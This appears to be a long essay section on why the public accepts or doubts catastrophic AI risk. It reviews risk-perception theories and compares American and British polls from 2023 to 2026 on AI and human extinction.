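For *Prompts and Prayers*, Chereș, Groza and colleagues collected 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, including ones on Christianity and on the singularity. They used a language model to extract 7,857 religious or spiritual statements and group them by theme. Users compared superintelligence to God, the singularity to the end times, and typing a prompt to saying a prayer. The study can't show how common such talk is, because the researchers searched for phrases like "AI god" and "worship AI". They also didn't measure how the language affected readers.

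Geraci, Singler and Hughes did not measure this either, and it is unclear whether anyone has. In a simple experiment, researchers could randomly assign people to read the same warning about AI in plain words or in the language of prophecy, then ask them how likely a catastrophe is and whether governments should act to prevent it. They would need about 1,600 people for each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, and several times as many to test whether churchgoers and atheists react differently.

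## Why people accept some technological hazards as catastrophic and doubt others

People fear radiation from nuclear power stations more than radiation experts do, but they are less afraid than experts of X-rays and of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. Slovic (2012) reports in *The perception gap* that surveys in the United States and elsewhere have consistently found this. The pattern counts against both the view that the public resists warnings about technology and the view that it panics. A good theory has to explain why people fear some hazards more than experts do and others less, and ideally predict which response AI will provoke.

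### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from accident and economic statistics how much risk society accepts. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people tolerate about 1,000 times as much risk from something they choose, such as skiing, as from something imposed on them, such as food preservatives. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, explain that his method assumed society had already found a sensible balance between risks and benefits by trial and error. They and other psychologists doubted this and asked people directly.

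In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) surveyed 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon or their spouses. Participants judged either the risks or the benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, and said how much safer each would have to be for its risk to be acceptable. They also rated each one on nine scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can avoid it through skill, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once.

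The nine ratings were correlated. For example, people who thought a risk was voluntary usually thought it was controllable too. The psychologists therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions underlying such ratings, and found two. "Dread risk" is high for hazards that could kill many people at once and that people instinctively fear. "Unknown risk" is high for hazards that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood.

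Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans in 2013. The order in which people ranked the 30 risks had barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.83), and dread had become more important. Three of the hazards show how the ratings work:

| | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk (least risky item = 10) | 64 | 50 | 20 |
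| Dread (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Kills many people at once (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Controllable by the person exposed (1 to 7) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year and nuclear power hardly any, yet participants rated nuclear power as the greater risk.

Ignorance of death tolls only partly explains why people see some technologies as catastrophic and doubt the danger of others. In Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *Rating the Risks* (1979), League of Women Voters members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings closely followed average yearly deaths. Lay people's ratings did not, although their estimates of yearly deaths were fairly close to the technical ones. Their idea of risk evidently included other things, such as how many people could die in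 a disastrous year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in such a year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000.

An official study estimated that the worst credible reactor accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2 million chance of happening in any year. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary after reviewers found that the study had understated the uncertainty in its figures, so the public's greater fear was not clearly a mistake.

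On this theory, people should dread a superintelligence at least as much as a nuclear reactor, because it would be new, nobody outside a few companies would have chosen it, no individual could avoid it, and it could kill everyone at once. Chatbots, by contrast, are familiar, and people choose to use them and can easily close them. A survey question about "AI" could make people think of either, so small changes in wording may produce large changes in how much fear they report.

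Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) applied a version of the method to AI in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who work on AI to each rate 15 of 71 things that AI might do within ten years. On a scale from −100% (will not happen) to +100% (will happen), the academics put "AI destroys humanity" at −76% and the public put it at −20%. For AI that humans can no longer control, the figures were −24% and +18%. Experts and the public differ in the same direction on nuclear power.

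The gap between the public and the academics may be smaller than it looks, because the public's answers bunched towards the middle of the scale even where one would expect strong opinions. On a separate negative-to-positive scale, the public rated the destruction of humanity at −43%, compared with −81% among the academics. The public also rated AI that supervised their private lives as a greater personal risk (67%) than AI that destroyed humanity (42%). People who are unsure or not paying attention pull an average towards zero, which makes any far-fetched scenario look more likely.

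A more basic limit of the psychometric approach is that the 30 hazards Fischhoff and colleagues studied all existed, so participants judged how bad they were, not whether they were real. Dread may explain how strongly people feel about a superintelligence once they believe somebody could build one, but not why they would believe that.

People who fear a hazard do not always demand action on it, either. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave handguns the highest risk rating, 77, but on average considered the current level of risk about acceptable. They wanted motor vehicles, which they rated 50, to be five to eight times safer. In 1978, by contrast, people tended to want the largest reductions in the largest risks.

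Two dimensions may be too few. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) again found dread and the unknown as factors, but for half of the hazards it studied, uncontrollable and involuntary exposure formed a third. People might therefore feel differently about an AI that harms them by accident than about one they cannot stop, even if they dread both.

Accidents can change opinion out of proportion to the harm they do. The accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but it damaged the entire American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues think this happened because people took the accident as a sign of future trouble. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes more broadly how psychological, social and cultural processes can turn a risk that experts consider minor into a major public concern. A small AI accident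 could have a similar effect if it showed that engineers did not understand their own system.

### Dangers that suit a way of life

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected that psychometric studies ignore the social processes that determine which risks a society fears. In *Risk and Culture* (1982) they argued that no society can worry about everything, so each one picks out dangers that help it defend its way of life and that it can blame on people it already distrusts. The Lele of what was then Zaire suffered from many tropical diseases but worried mainly about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, which they blamed on wrongdoing. Douglas and Wildavsky thought American environmentalists, who distrusted big business, feared pollution for similar reasons.

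This theory easily explains why people view radiation from reactors and radiation from radon differently, since they can blame a power company for a reactor but have nobody to blame for radon.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his collaborators made the idea testable by survey. They call it cultural cognition, the tendency to judge risks in ways that fit the values of one's group. Their questionnaires place people on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to communitarianism, the view that society should look after its members.

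For *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (2012), Kahan, Peters and colleagues asked 1,540 Americans to rate the risk of climate change and tested their scientific knowledge and skill with numbers. People who scored higher were very slightly less worried about climate change. If people doubted it because they did not understand the science, higher scorers should have been more worried. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, the less concerned people got an average of 12.6 questions right out of 22, and the more concerned people got 12.3.

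That tiny difference was the net result of two opposite trends. People who scored higher were more worried if they were egalitarian communitarians and less worried if they were hierarchical individualists, so the two groups disagreed most among their highest scorers.

Kahan and colleagues explain this as a conflict between personal and collective interests. One person's opinion has practically no effect on the climate, but a person can lose friends by holding the wrong one. People who are good at reasoning use their skill to defend what their friends believe. But the survey could not rule out the simpler explanation that well-informed people know more about what commentators on their own side think, and trust them.

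Not every technology divides people in this way. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) studied a large American survey and found the same pattern for climate change. They also found it for stem cells, the Big Bang and human evolution, where people divided by religion as well as politics. They found little sign of it for genetically modified food or nanotechnology.

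Cultural theory predicts that egalitarians will fear AI because a few rich companies are building it, and that individualists will doubt the danger because they dislike regulation. So far the evidence fits these predictions poorly. Some of the loudest warnings come from the heads of those companies, and in YouGov's 2025 poll, described earlier, equal shares of Democrats and Republicans named AI as a likely cause of human extinction. In this respect, AI looked more like nanotechnology than climate change.

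According to the theory of cultural cognition, that could change if one side took up the cause. The people who knew most about AI would then disagree most, and lessons on how language models work would do little to reduce their disagreement.

### Defending the industrial order

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck published *Risk Society* in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. He argued that industrial countries used to quarrel mainly about how to share wealth, but increasingly quarrel about how to share the dangers of producing it. Nobody can see radiation or pesticide residues, so people have to ask experts whether they are safe, and the experts often work for the institutions that created the danger. So many organisations contribute to each hazard that none of them has to answer for it, which Beck called "organised irresponsibility". Citizens grow suspicious and begin to question the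 progress they used to take for granted, a process Beck called "reflexive" modernisation.

AI fits Beck's description well. The companies that build the most capable systems also do much of the testing, and the public cannot see a misaligned goal, just as it cannot see radiation. Beck's theory therefore predicts growing distrust of AI developers. It is less useful for predicting whether people will fear extinction or more ordinary harms, such as surveillance.

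The American sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap accept much of Beck's account but think he overlooked organised opposition. In *Anti-reflexivity* (2010) they describe how American conservatives and industry groups defended industrial capitalism by attacking the science that identified its harms. If they are right, conservatives will distrust "impact science", which studies the damage industry does, but not "production science", which gives industry new products.

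In *The influence of political ideology on trust in science* (2013), McCright and colleagues compared trust in two kinds of scientists among 798 American adults. Conservatives trusted impact scientists, who study the environmental and health effects of industry, less than liberals did. But they trusted production scientists, who develop new products and technologies, more than liberals did, so their lower trust did not extend to all scientists.

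Applied to AI, the thesis predicts that the same people will admire the engineers who build AI and dismiss the researchers who study how it could go wrong. It also predicts organised resistance to regulation. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites new American political funds meant to help elect legislators who are inclined not to regulate AI. The funds are evidence of what their donors want, but they don't show that voters' beliefs have changed as a result.

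AI differs from climate change in that many of the people warning about it are production scientists, who develop the technology. Geoffrey Hinton helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, and in September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. A conservative who trusts people who make things has a reason to listen to these warnings, so the anti-reflexivity thesis may predict more doubt about AI risk than there will be.

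### Disliking the remedy

People may also doubt a problem because they dislike what they would have to do about it. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call this solution aversion. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), they gave Republicans and Democrats the same scientific forecast that global temperatures would rise by 3.2°F this century. Some participants read about a government regulation remedy, such as a carbon tax, and others about a free-market remedy, such as innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the forecast when the remedy was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. The choice of remedy did not affect whether Democrats accepted the forecast.

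Liberals showed the same bias about crime. When the proposed answer to violent burglaries was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how common such burglaries were. The experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, so the true effects could be much smaller than these figures.

Solution aversion can explain both attitudes described at the start of this section. People who dislike large companies lose nothing by fearing nuclear power, because the remedy is to close the power stations, but anyone who fears X-rays may have to refuse a scan they need.

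The theory predicts that people's doubts about AI risk will depend on which remedy they have in mind. People who think the only remedy is a global authority controlling every data centre would be more sceptical than people who have heard about compulsory insurance or independent safety tests. People who rely on AI at work would resist the idea of a ban and therefore doubt the danger that would justify it. A believer who regards world government as the work of the Antichrist would have an especially strong motive to doubt the risk.

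The motive does not always succeed, since Peter Thiel rejects the remedy without denying the hazard.

### Feeling out of control

Kay also helped develop the theory of compensatory control, according to which people who feel they have lost control of their lives look for order in an outside source, such as God, government or scientific progress. In *God and the Government* (2008), he and his colleagues asked some people to recall an event they had controlled and others to recall one they had not. Those who recalled a lack of control then expressed stronger belief in a God who controls events. Rutjens, van Harreveld and van der Pligt reported a similar effect on faith in progress in *Yes We Can* (2010).

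If the theory is right, news about dangerous AI could make people more confident in whatever reassures them. A frightened Christian might trust more firmly in providence, and a frightened atheist might become surer that engineers will solve the problem. Religion would not then make anyone unusually complacent, since both would be responding to fear in the same way.

The religious half of this evidence did not replicate. In *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (2018), Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers, Kay and colleagues repeated the experiment with 829 people in the United States and the Netherlands. The study was a registered report, so a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data. They found moderate to strong evidence that recalling a lack of control did not strengthen belief in a controlling God in either country.

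American participants who generally felt less in control of their lives believed more strongly in a controlling God, but the correlation was absent among Dutch participants. The theory predicts this correlation, but it would also appear if churches taught people that God, rather than they themselves, controls their lives. The finding about faith in progress needs an equally large replication before anyone relies on it.

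Even if the effects were real, the theory would not easily explain why many ordinary people marched against nuclear power. They could not control a reactor, so according to the theory they should have taken comfort in the government that regulated it.

### Making more than people can imagine

The German philosopher Günther Anders thought people did not fear the atomic bomb enough because human imagination is limited. In *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956), he described a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. A person can mourn one death and perhaps picture ten, but cannot picture a million, and so never feels the horror that might have held people back. Anders added that belief in progress makes the problem worse, because people who expect history to keep improving find it hard to imagine that it could stop. He wanted people to stretch their imaginations through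 deliberate practice.

According to Anders's theory, AI should widen the gap between what people can make and what they can imagine, since even its makers cannot picture what a mind far cleverer than theirs would do. But the theory explains only why people doubt some hazards, not why they accept others as catastrophic. The public's fear of nuclear power seems to contradict it. A defender could reply that the public should have been even more afraid, but that reply makes the theory almost impossible to test.

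Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, propose three more specific reasons why warnings of extinction fail to move people:

- people avoid thinking about their own deaths;
- they underestimate exponential growth;
- they pay little attention to dangers unconnected with their own lives.

A made-up example shows how underestimating exponential growth could lead people to doubt a forecast. If an AI system's ability doubles every four months, it doubles six times in two years and becomes 2⁶ = 64 times as great. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same amount of improvement every four months will predict that it becomes only 1 + 6 = 7 times as great, so a forecast of 64 times will sound absurd to them.

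Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Campaigners can use that result, but it does not show that any of the three barriers made the existential risk messages do worse. Participants may instead have thought that losing a job was more likely than extinction.

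The first barrier, which comes from terror management theory, has the weakest support. The theory holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world. *Many Labs 4* (2022) tested a classic version of this effect on about 2,200 people in 21 laboratories and failed to reproduce it. Fear of death also did not stop people from joining the campaigns against nuclear weapons in the 1980s.

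Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people accepted the nuclear threat as catastrophic because they had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many could remember bombed cities from the Second World War. AI has caused no comparable disaster. Films such as *The Terminator* provide images, but they also make an AI takeover look like something that happens only in films. If public concern depends on vivid experience, it will follow events rather than arguments. In three experiments with more than 10,000 Americans and Britons, Hoes and Gilardi of the University of Zurich found that people worried more about immediate harms, such as job losses and discrimination, than about AI threatening humanity. Concern about the immediate harms remained high even after participants had read dramatic warnings.

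### How lay people judge extinction

People might believe that AI could end humanity and still not see why this would be worse than other disasters. Schubert, Caviola and Faber studied such judgements in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, with three possible outcomes:

1. There is no catastrophe.
2. A catastrophe kills 80% of people.
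3. A catastrophe kills everyone.

Most people rank these outcomes from best to worst in that order, but they can differ on whether the step from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 3 is bigger. Although the first step adds far more deaths, humanity could recover from outcome 2, whereas outcome 3 also prevents all future generations. Parfit thought the second step was much bigger. People who agree with him consider extinction uniquely bad.

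The researchers put the question to 1,251 Britons and then to 855 Americans, each of whom saw one of five versions. The table shows how many of those who ranked the outcomes in the usual order thought the second step was bigger.

| Version | Britons | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras, not humans | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody dies | 47% | 29% |
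| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| A promise that the future would be long and wonderful | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and infertility versions suggest that people think less about the future when they are thinking about people dying, although the American result for infertility could be due to chance. The last two versions suggest that people do value the distant future when somebody mentions it. A reminder of a sentence or two partly closed the gap, which is more hopeful than Anders's account. However, some participants may have guessed which answer the reminder was meant to produce.

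Ruth, the imagined believer, leaves distant generations out of her reasoning because of her doctrine, but most of the British and American participants did the same without needing a doctrine. In this respect she is a typical member of the public. People who work on existential risk are unusual, since they consistently judged extinction uniquely bad in a further study.

People can give extinction low priority and still think it important to prevent. In a separate American sample of 183, 78% called human extinction bad, and the average rating for how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6.0 out of 7. Participants also rated work to prevent it as more important than other areas of government, including health care and education. Coleman and colleagues' sample, which had to rank eight issues, put extinction sixth. The results probably differ because people can rate every issue highly, but a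 ranking forces them to put some issues below others.

The evidence is still thin. The Oregon Research Institute calls the scientific literature "scanty" and is running national surveys and experiments on public views of extinction until 2028, with funding from the US government.

### Assuming that the hazard is real

One objection to many of these theories is that they explain doubt as a failure. Words like "denial" and "blindness" make sense only if the danger is real. McCright and Dunlap could take global warming for granted because thermometers had recorded it. Nobody has a comparable record of superintelligence. If the danger is small, people who doubt it are right, and their doubt needs no more explanation than any other correct belief.

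The same objection applies to theories that explain fear. *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) proposes that people's perceptions of AI depend on how close they are to it, how much they know about it and how the media present it. It ends with a framework for making AI seem less threatening, so that people can embrace it more confidently while its risks are managed. This aim makes sense only if AI is less threatening than people think.

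A guide published by the National Academies in the United States goes further and calls the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risks misconceived. The guide is right that experts also rely on judgement, as the reactor study showed. But some judgements are better than others, and whether a reactor will kill 10,000 people doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. With AI, however, there is no record yet against which to check either side's answers.

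Some of the evidence holds despite this objection because it does not depend on who is right. Campbell and Kay changed only the proposed remedy, which has no bearing on whether a warming forecast is correct. Republicans who doubted the forecast because the remedy was a carbon tax were reasoning badly, even if the forecast was wrong. Kahan and colleagues' finding that two groups disagree more as they know more is nearly as useful, because at least one of the groups is probably not following the evidence, though the survey cannot show which.

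Dread, the Promethean gap and anti-reflexivity don't pass this test. Someone could dread AI because it is dangerous, fail to imagine a catastrophe because none is coming, or defend the AI industry because it does more good than harm.

### Reasoned doubt and motivated dismissal

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, try to distinguish denialists, who dismiss the idea that AI is dangerous, from sceptics, who accept that there is some danger but question its extent and want more research. The distinction is useful, but the survey then classifies both groups' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so it has no category for sceptical arguments that are correct.

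Some of its replies to sceptics are nevertheless strong. Many sceptics argued that superintelligence was too far away to worry about, perhaps by centuries, a prediction that looks much less plausible now. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that even a distant danger may need early work, because nobody knows how long it will take to make such a system safe. If building it takes 25 years and learning to control it takes 20, work on control can safely wait only five years. To the argument that we understand intelligence too poorly to prepare, they reply that not understanding a machine gives us little reason to trust it.

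Other examples show that reasonable disagreement can be mistaken for error. The survey quotes Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, because he thought there was a 90% chance that things would go well by default. But someone who makes a career of reducing a 10% chance of disaster is not dismissing it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also describe denialists as people who think the benefits of AI far outweigh its risks, but someone could conclude that after weighing both honestly. To their credit, they decline to guess at sceptics' hidden motives.

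In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find where optimists and pessimists about AI disagree, without judging either side. They used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models broke each argument into premises of five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The researchers then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs to find the root disagreements, meaning those that did not depend on any other.

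A comparison of 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk found that 82% of the pairs contradicted each other. In an average pair, 40% of the root disagreements were about causes and 26% about forecasts, while only 19% were about current facts and 11% about values. Disagreements about whether AI companions are good for people seemed to involve values and definitions more, but the sample was too small to be sure.

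The pattern appears in the disagreement between the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist who co-wrote the survey of sceptics. Neither thinks extinction would be acceptable, and they disagree about claims that evidence could bear on. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and good AI systems to counter bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that no one can guarantee control of a system that rewrites itself, and that humanity would have no second chance after a failure.

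This shows that reasoned doubt about AI risk exists, but not how common it is. Podcast guests are not typical of the public, and people who doubt the risk for other reasons also argue about causes and forecasts. An investor who wants to avoid regulation will say that superintelligence is far away rather than that profits matter more than lives. The theory of cultural cognition also predicts that people with different values will argue about facts. Koçak and colleagues accept that people's public arguments may not be the reasoning that led them to their opinions.

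A better way to tell the two apart is to see what changes a person's mind. Someone with LeCun's view should become more worried if AI abilities jumped suddenly, or if a serious failure proved impossible to reverse. Someone who would find a new reason to stay calm whatever happened probably doesn't hold their view for the reasons they give. A person's estimate of the danger also shouldn't fall when they hear that the remedy is a tax. Believers in AI risk should pass the same tests, so they should lower their estimates if capable systems keep behaving well in conditions that they expected to cause trouble.

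Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about forecasts could become conflicts of identity and values. If doubting AI risk became a sign of loyalty to a party or a church, fewer people would change their minds in response to a new laboratory result than could today, and the best-informed might be the least likely to do so.

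## How far the public accepts that AI could be catastrophic

Most Americans do not dismiss the idea that AI could end humanity, but few rank it among their top concerns. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and did not name AI in their top two.

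About 2% of voters (27 − 25) both thought extinction likely and prioritised AI. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27), compared with roughly 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes these estimates imprecise, but thinking extinction likely seems to have made very little difference to whether voters prioritised AI. About two-thirds of those who prioritised it did not think extinction likely, so they presumably had other worries, such as jobs.

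### American opinion in 2026

General unease about AI is widespread. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Bentley University and Gallup found that nearly four in ten Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier (Semafor, *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*). Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes had been improving for two years before that rise.

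People can give all of these answers without believing that AI might kill everyone. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told reporters for the AP-NORC poll that he mainly worried that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also brought up *The Terminator*, but said he did not know where AI was "going to land".

When pollsters ask directly, fewer people see a high risk of extinction from AI than of more ordinary harms. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The figures were 73% for AI hacking secure computers, 65% for eliminating many jobs and 62% for leaving people unable to make their own decisions.

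Americans do rank AI high among their fears when the danger is more immediate, such as harm to politics or the economy. Chapman University included questions about AI in its yearly survey of fears for the first time in April 2026. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the results, lists the fear that AI will harm politics third, at 51.9%, behind corrupt officials and a new world war, and the fear that it will harm the economy seventh.

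### The trend since 2023

The earliest large poll on AI and extinction dates from April 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Later that month YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how likely this was, and 44% thought it was at least somewhat likely.

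In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 adults a similar question for Yahoo News, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The nine-point rise is larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size, but the question's wording had also changed.

Polls with milder wording show no rise. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that in July 2023 about three in four Democrats, and the same share of Republicans, believed AI "could eventually pose a threat" to the existence of the human race. The AI Policy Institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, commissioned that survey. In September 2026, 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most Americans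 therefore seem to have accepted the possibility by 2023, and any growth has been in how many think it likely.

Democrats and Republicans may be moving apart in their views on AI. Besides the 2023 result, *Study Report* (Travis M.) found no link between politics and overall concern about AI among 403 Americans in October 2025, and no significant link between religiosity and concern. But in the October 2026 ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Views on the pace of AI show a similar change. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. By then, President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax" and opposed a slowdown. These polls used different methods, so they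 cannot prove that the gap has widened, but cultural cognition theory predicts that it would widen once a party's leader takes a side.

### How the question makes the answer

People can cite real polls to argue either that the public fears extinction (73%) or that it doesn't (4%). The table below adds three sources to those already described. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports a Politico poll from September 2026. The other two are surveys by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, one of Americans (Rethink Priorities (2023)) and one of 1,452 British adults in summer 2024 (Rethink Priorities).

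| What people said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| I am concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, US, September 2026 | 73% |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico, US, September 2026 | 63% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity | Yahoo/YouGov, US, October 2025 | 53% |
| There is a high risk of extinction from AI | ABC/Post/Ipsos, US, October 2026 | 33% |
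| Extinction from AI is likely | The Argument, US voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is one of the three likeliest causes of extinction (unprompted) | Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | 9% |
| AI is one of my top two issues | The Argument, US voters, May–June 2026 | 6% |
| AI is the single likeliest cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | 4% |

One person could agree with the first two statements and none of the others. Suppose a voter, Maria, thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity. She finds that alarming, so she tells Quinnipiac she is concerned and tells Politico that the risk is moderate, but she would not call a 10% chance "likely". When asked for three likely causes of extinction, she names nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, because she thinks each is more probable than AI. She can barely pay her rent or her medical bills,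 so her top two issues are the economy and health care. If a new argument raised her estimate to 60%, she would call extinction likely and might well name AI first among the causes, but her top two issues could stay the same.

Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. YouGov set no time limit that month and got 44%. Part of that difference may come from the answer options, since Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" and YouGov did not.

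Unprompted questions get low figures because people have to think of AI by themselves. When YouGov gave Britons a list of threats in 2023 and let them choose up to three, 17% chose AI, compared with the 9% who named it without a list. The other threats got lower figures with a list than without one. Climate change got 38% with a list and 58% without, probably because nearly everyone in the unprompted survey filled in all three spaces. Rethink Priorities suggests that people either seldom think of AI as a cause of extinction but find it plausible when they see it on a list, or do think of it but fear looking silly.

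The second explanation has some support. Rethink Priorities asked its American respondents what percentage of other people thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, somewhat higher than the 9% who said so themselves. People who are shy about their own opinion may reveal it when they guess at other people's, though the respondents may also have guessed badly.

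Answers to questions about priorities vary just as much. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports that 44% of registered voters called AI "very important" to their midterm vote, far more than The Argument's 6%. But Pew let voters call any number of issues very important, and the percentages for its 16 issues add up to 823, so the average voter chose about eight. If voters had then picked two of their eight at random, about 11% (44 × 2/8.23) would have had AI in their top two. Most of the gap between 44% and 6% therefore comes from the number of choices allowed. AI still ranked only 11th of Pew's 16 issues, and the economy ranked first with 84%.

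Some questions also combine two opinions. Rowland, in *Most Americans Want Government To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 33% of voters in April 2025 chose a statement saying both that AI threatens humanity and that the federal government must regulate it. The other statements all left out the threat to humanity, so none of them matched the views of someone who feared extinction but distrusted federal regulators.

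How pollsters describe AI can affect answers even more. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. About two months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Monmouth also offered fewer choices, and 46% of its respondents chose equal good and harm, compared with 19% in the later survey.

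Americans' support for slowing AI down is less sensitive to wording than their estimates of the danger are, perhaps because supporting a slowdown requires only a general sense that AI is moving too fast. YouGov randomly assigned people to three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some AI development. Support was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it cited technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply.

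Differences in country, date and sample also matter, though they explain less than the differences in the questions. The 9% comes from Britain in 2024 and the 27% from American voters in 2026, so the two figures are not directly comparable. An earlier survey by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, found that about 7% of Americans named AI without a prompt, so the low figure is not peculiar to Britain. The British figure might be out of date, however, because human extinction from AI was in the news much more in September 2026 than in 2024.

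### What agreement with a poll question shows

Someone who tells a pollster that AI will probably destroy humanity may have believed it for years, may have first thought about it when asked, or may just be expressing a dislike of AI companies. The polls contain some evidence for each explanation.

Poll totals stay about the same when pollsters change the surrounding questions, which is evidence that the public holds a real opinion. Critics of YouGov's first 2023 poll thought it had primed people by first asking about superhuman intelligence and "profound risks to society". When YouGov asked again, it moved or removed those questions, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible. The share who were concerned was 46% both times. Individuals may still be inconsistent, because people who change their minds in opposite directions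 cancel out in the total.

The same poll also gives reasons for doubt. Before they were asked about any particular cause, 43% of people said they were concerned about the end of the human race. Yet 46% then said they were concerned that AI would end it, and 66% that nuclear weapons would. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending, so naming a cause apparently created some of the concern. A quarter of Americans also thought an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, so part of the 44% for AI probably reflects a readiness to call any vivid disaster "somewhat likely".

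People's numerical estimates are no firmer. In another survey by Rethink Priorities, Americans' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. Coleman and colleagues' American sample, described earlier, gave a median of 5% for extinction this century from *any* cause. The samples differed, but extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from AI, so a median three times higher for AI alone suggests that many people have no settled number in mind.

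General distrust explains part of the pattern. Travis M. asked people about 16 possible problems with AI, from deepfakes to superintelligence. Those who worried about one tended to worry about the others, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. Some of that may come from people who choose high numbers on every scale. But Rethink Priorities found something similar with different questions. Expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted daily worry better than expecting extinction did. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

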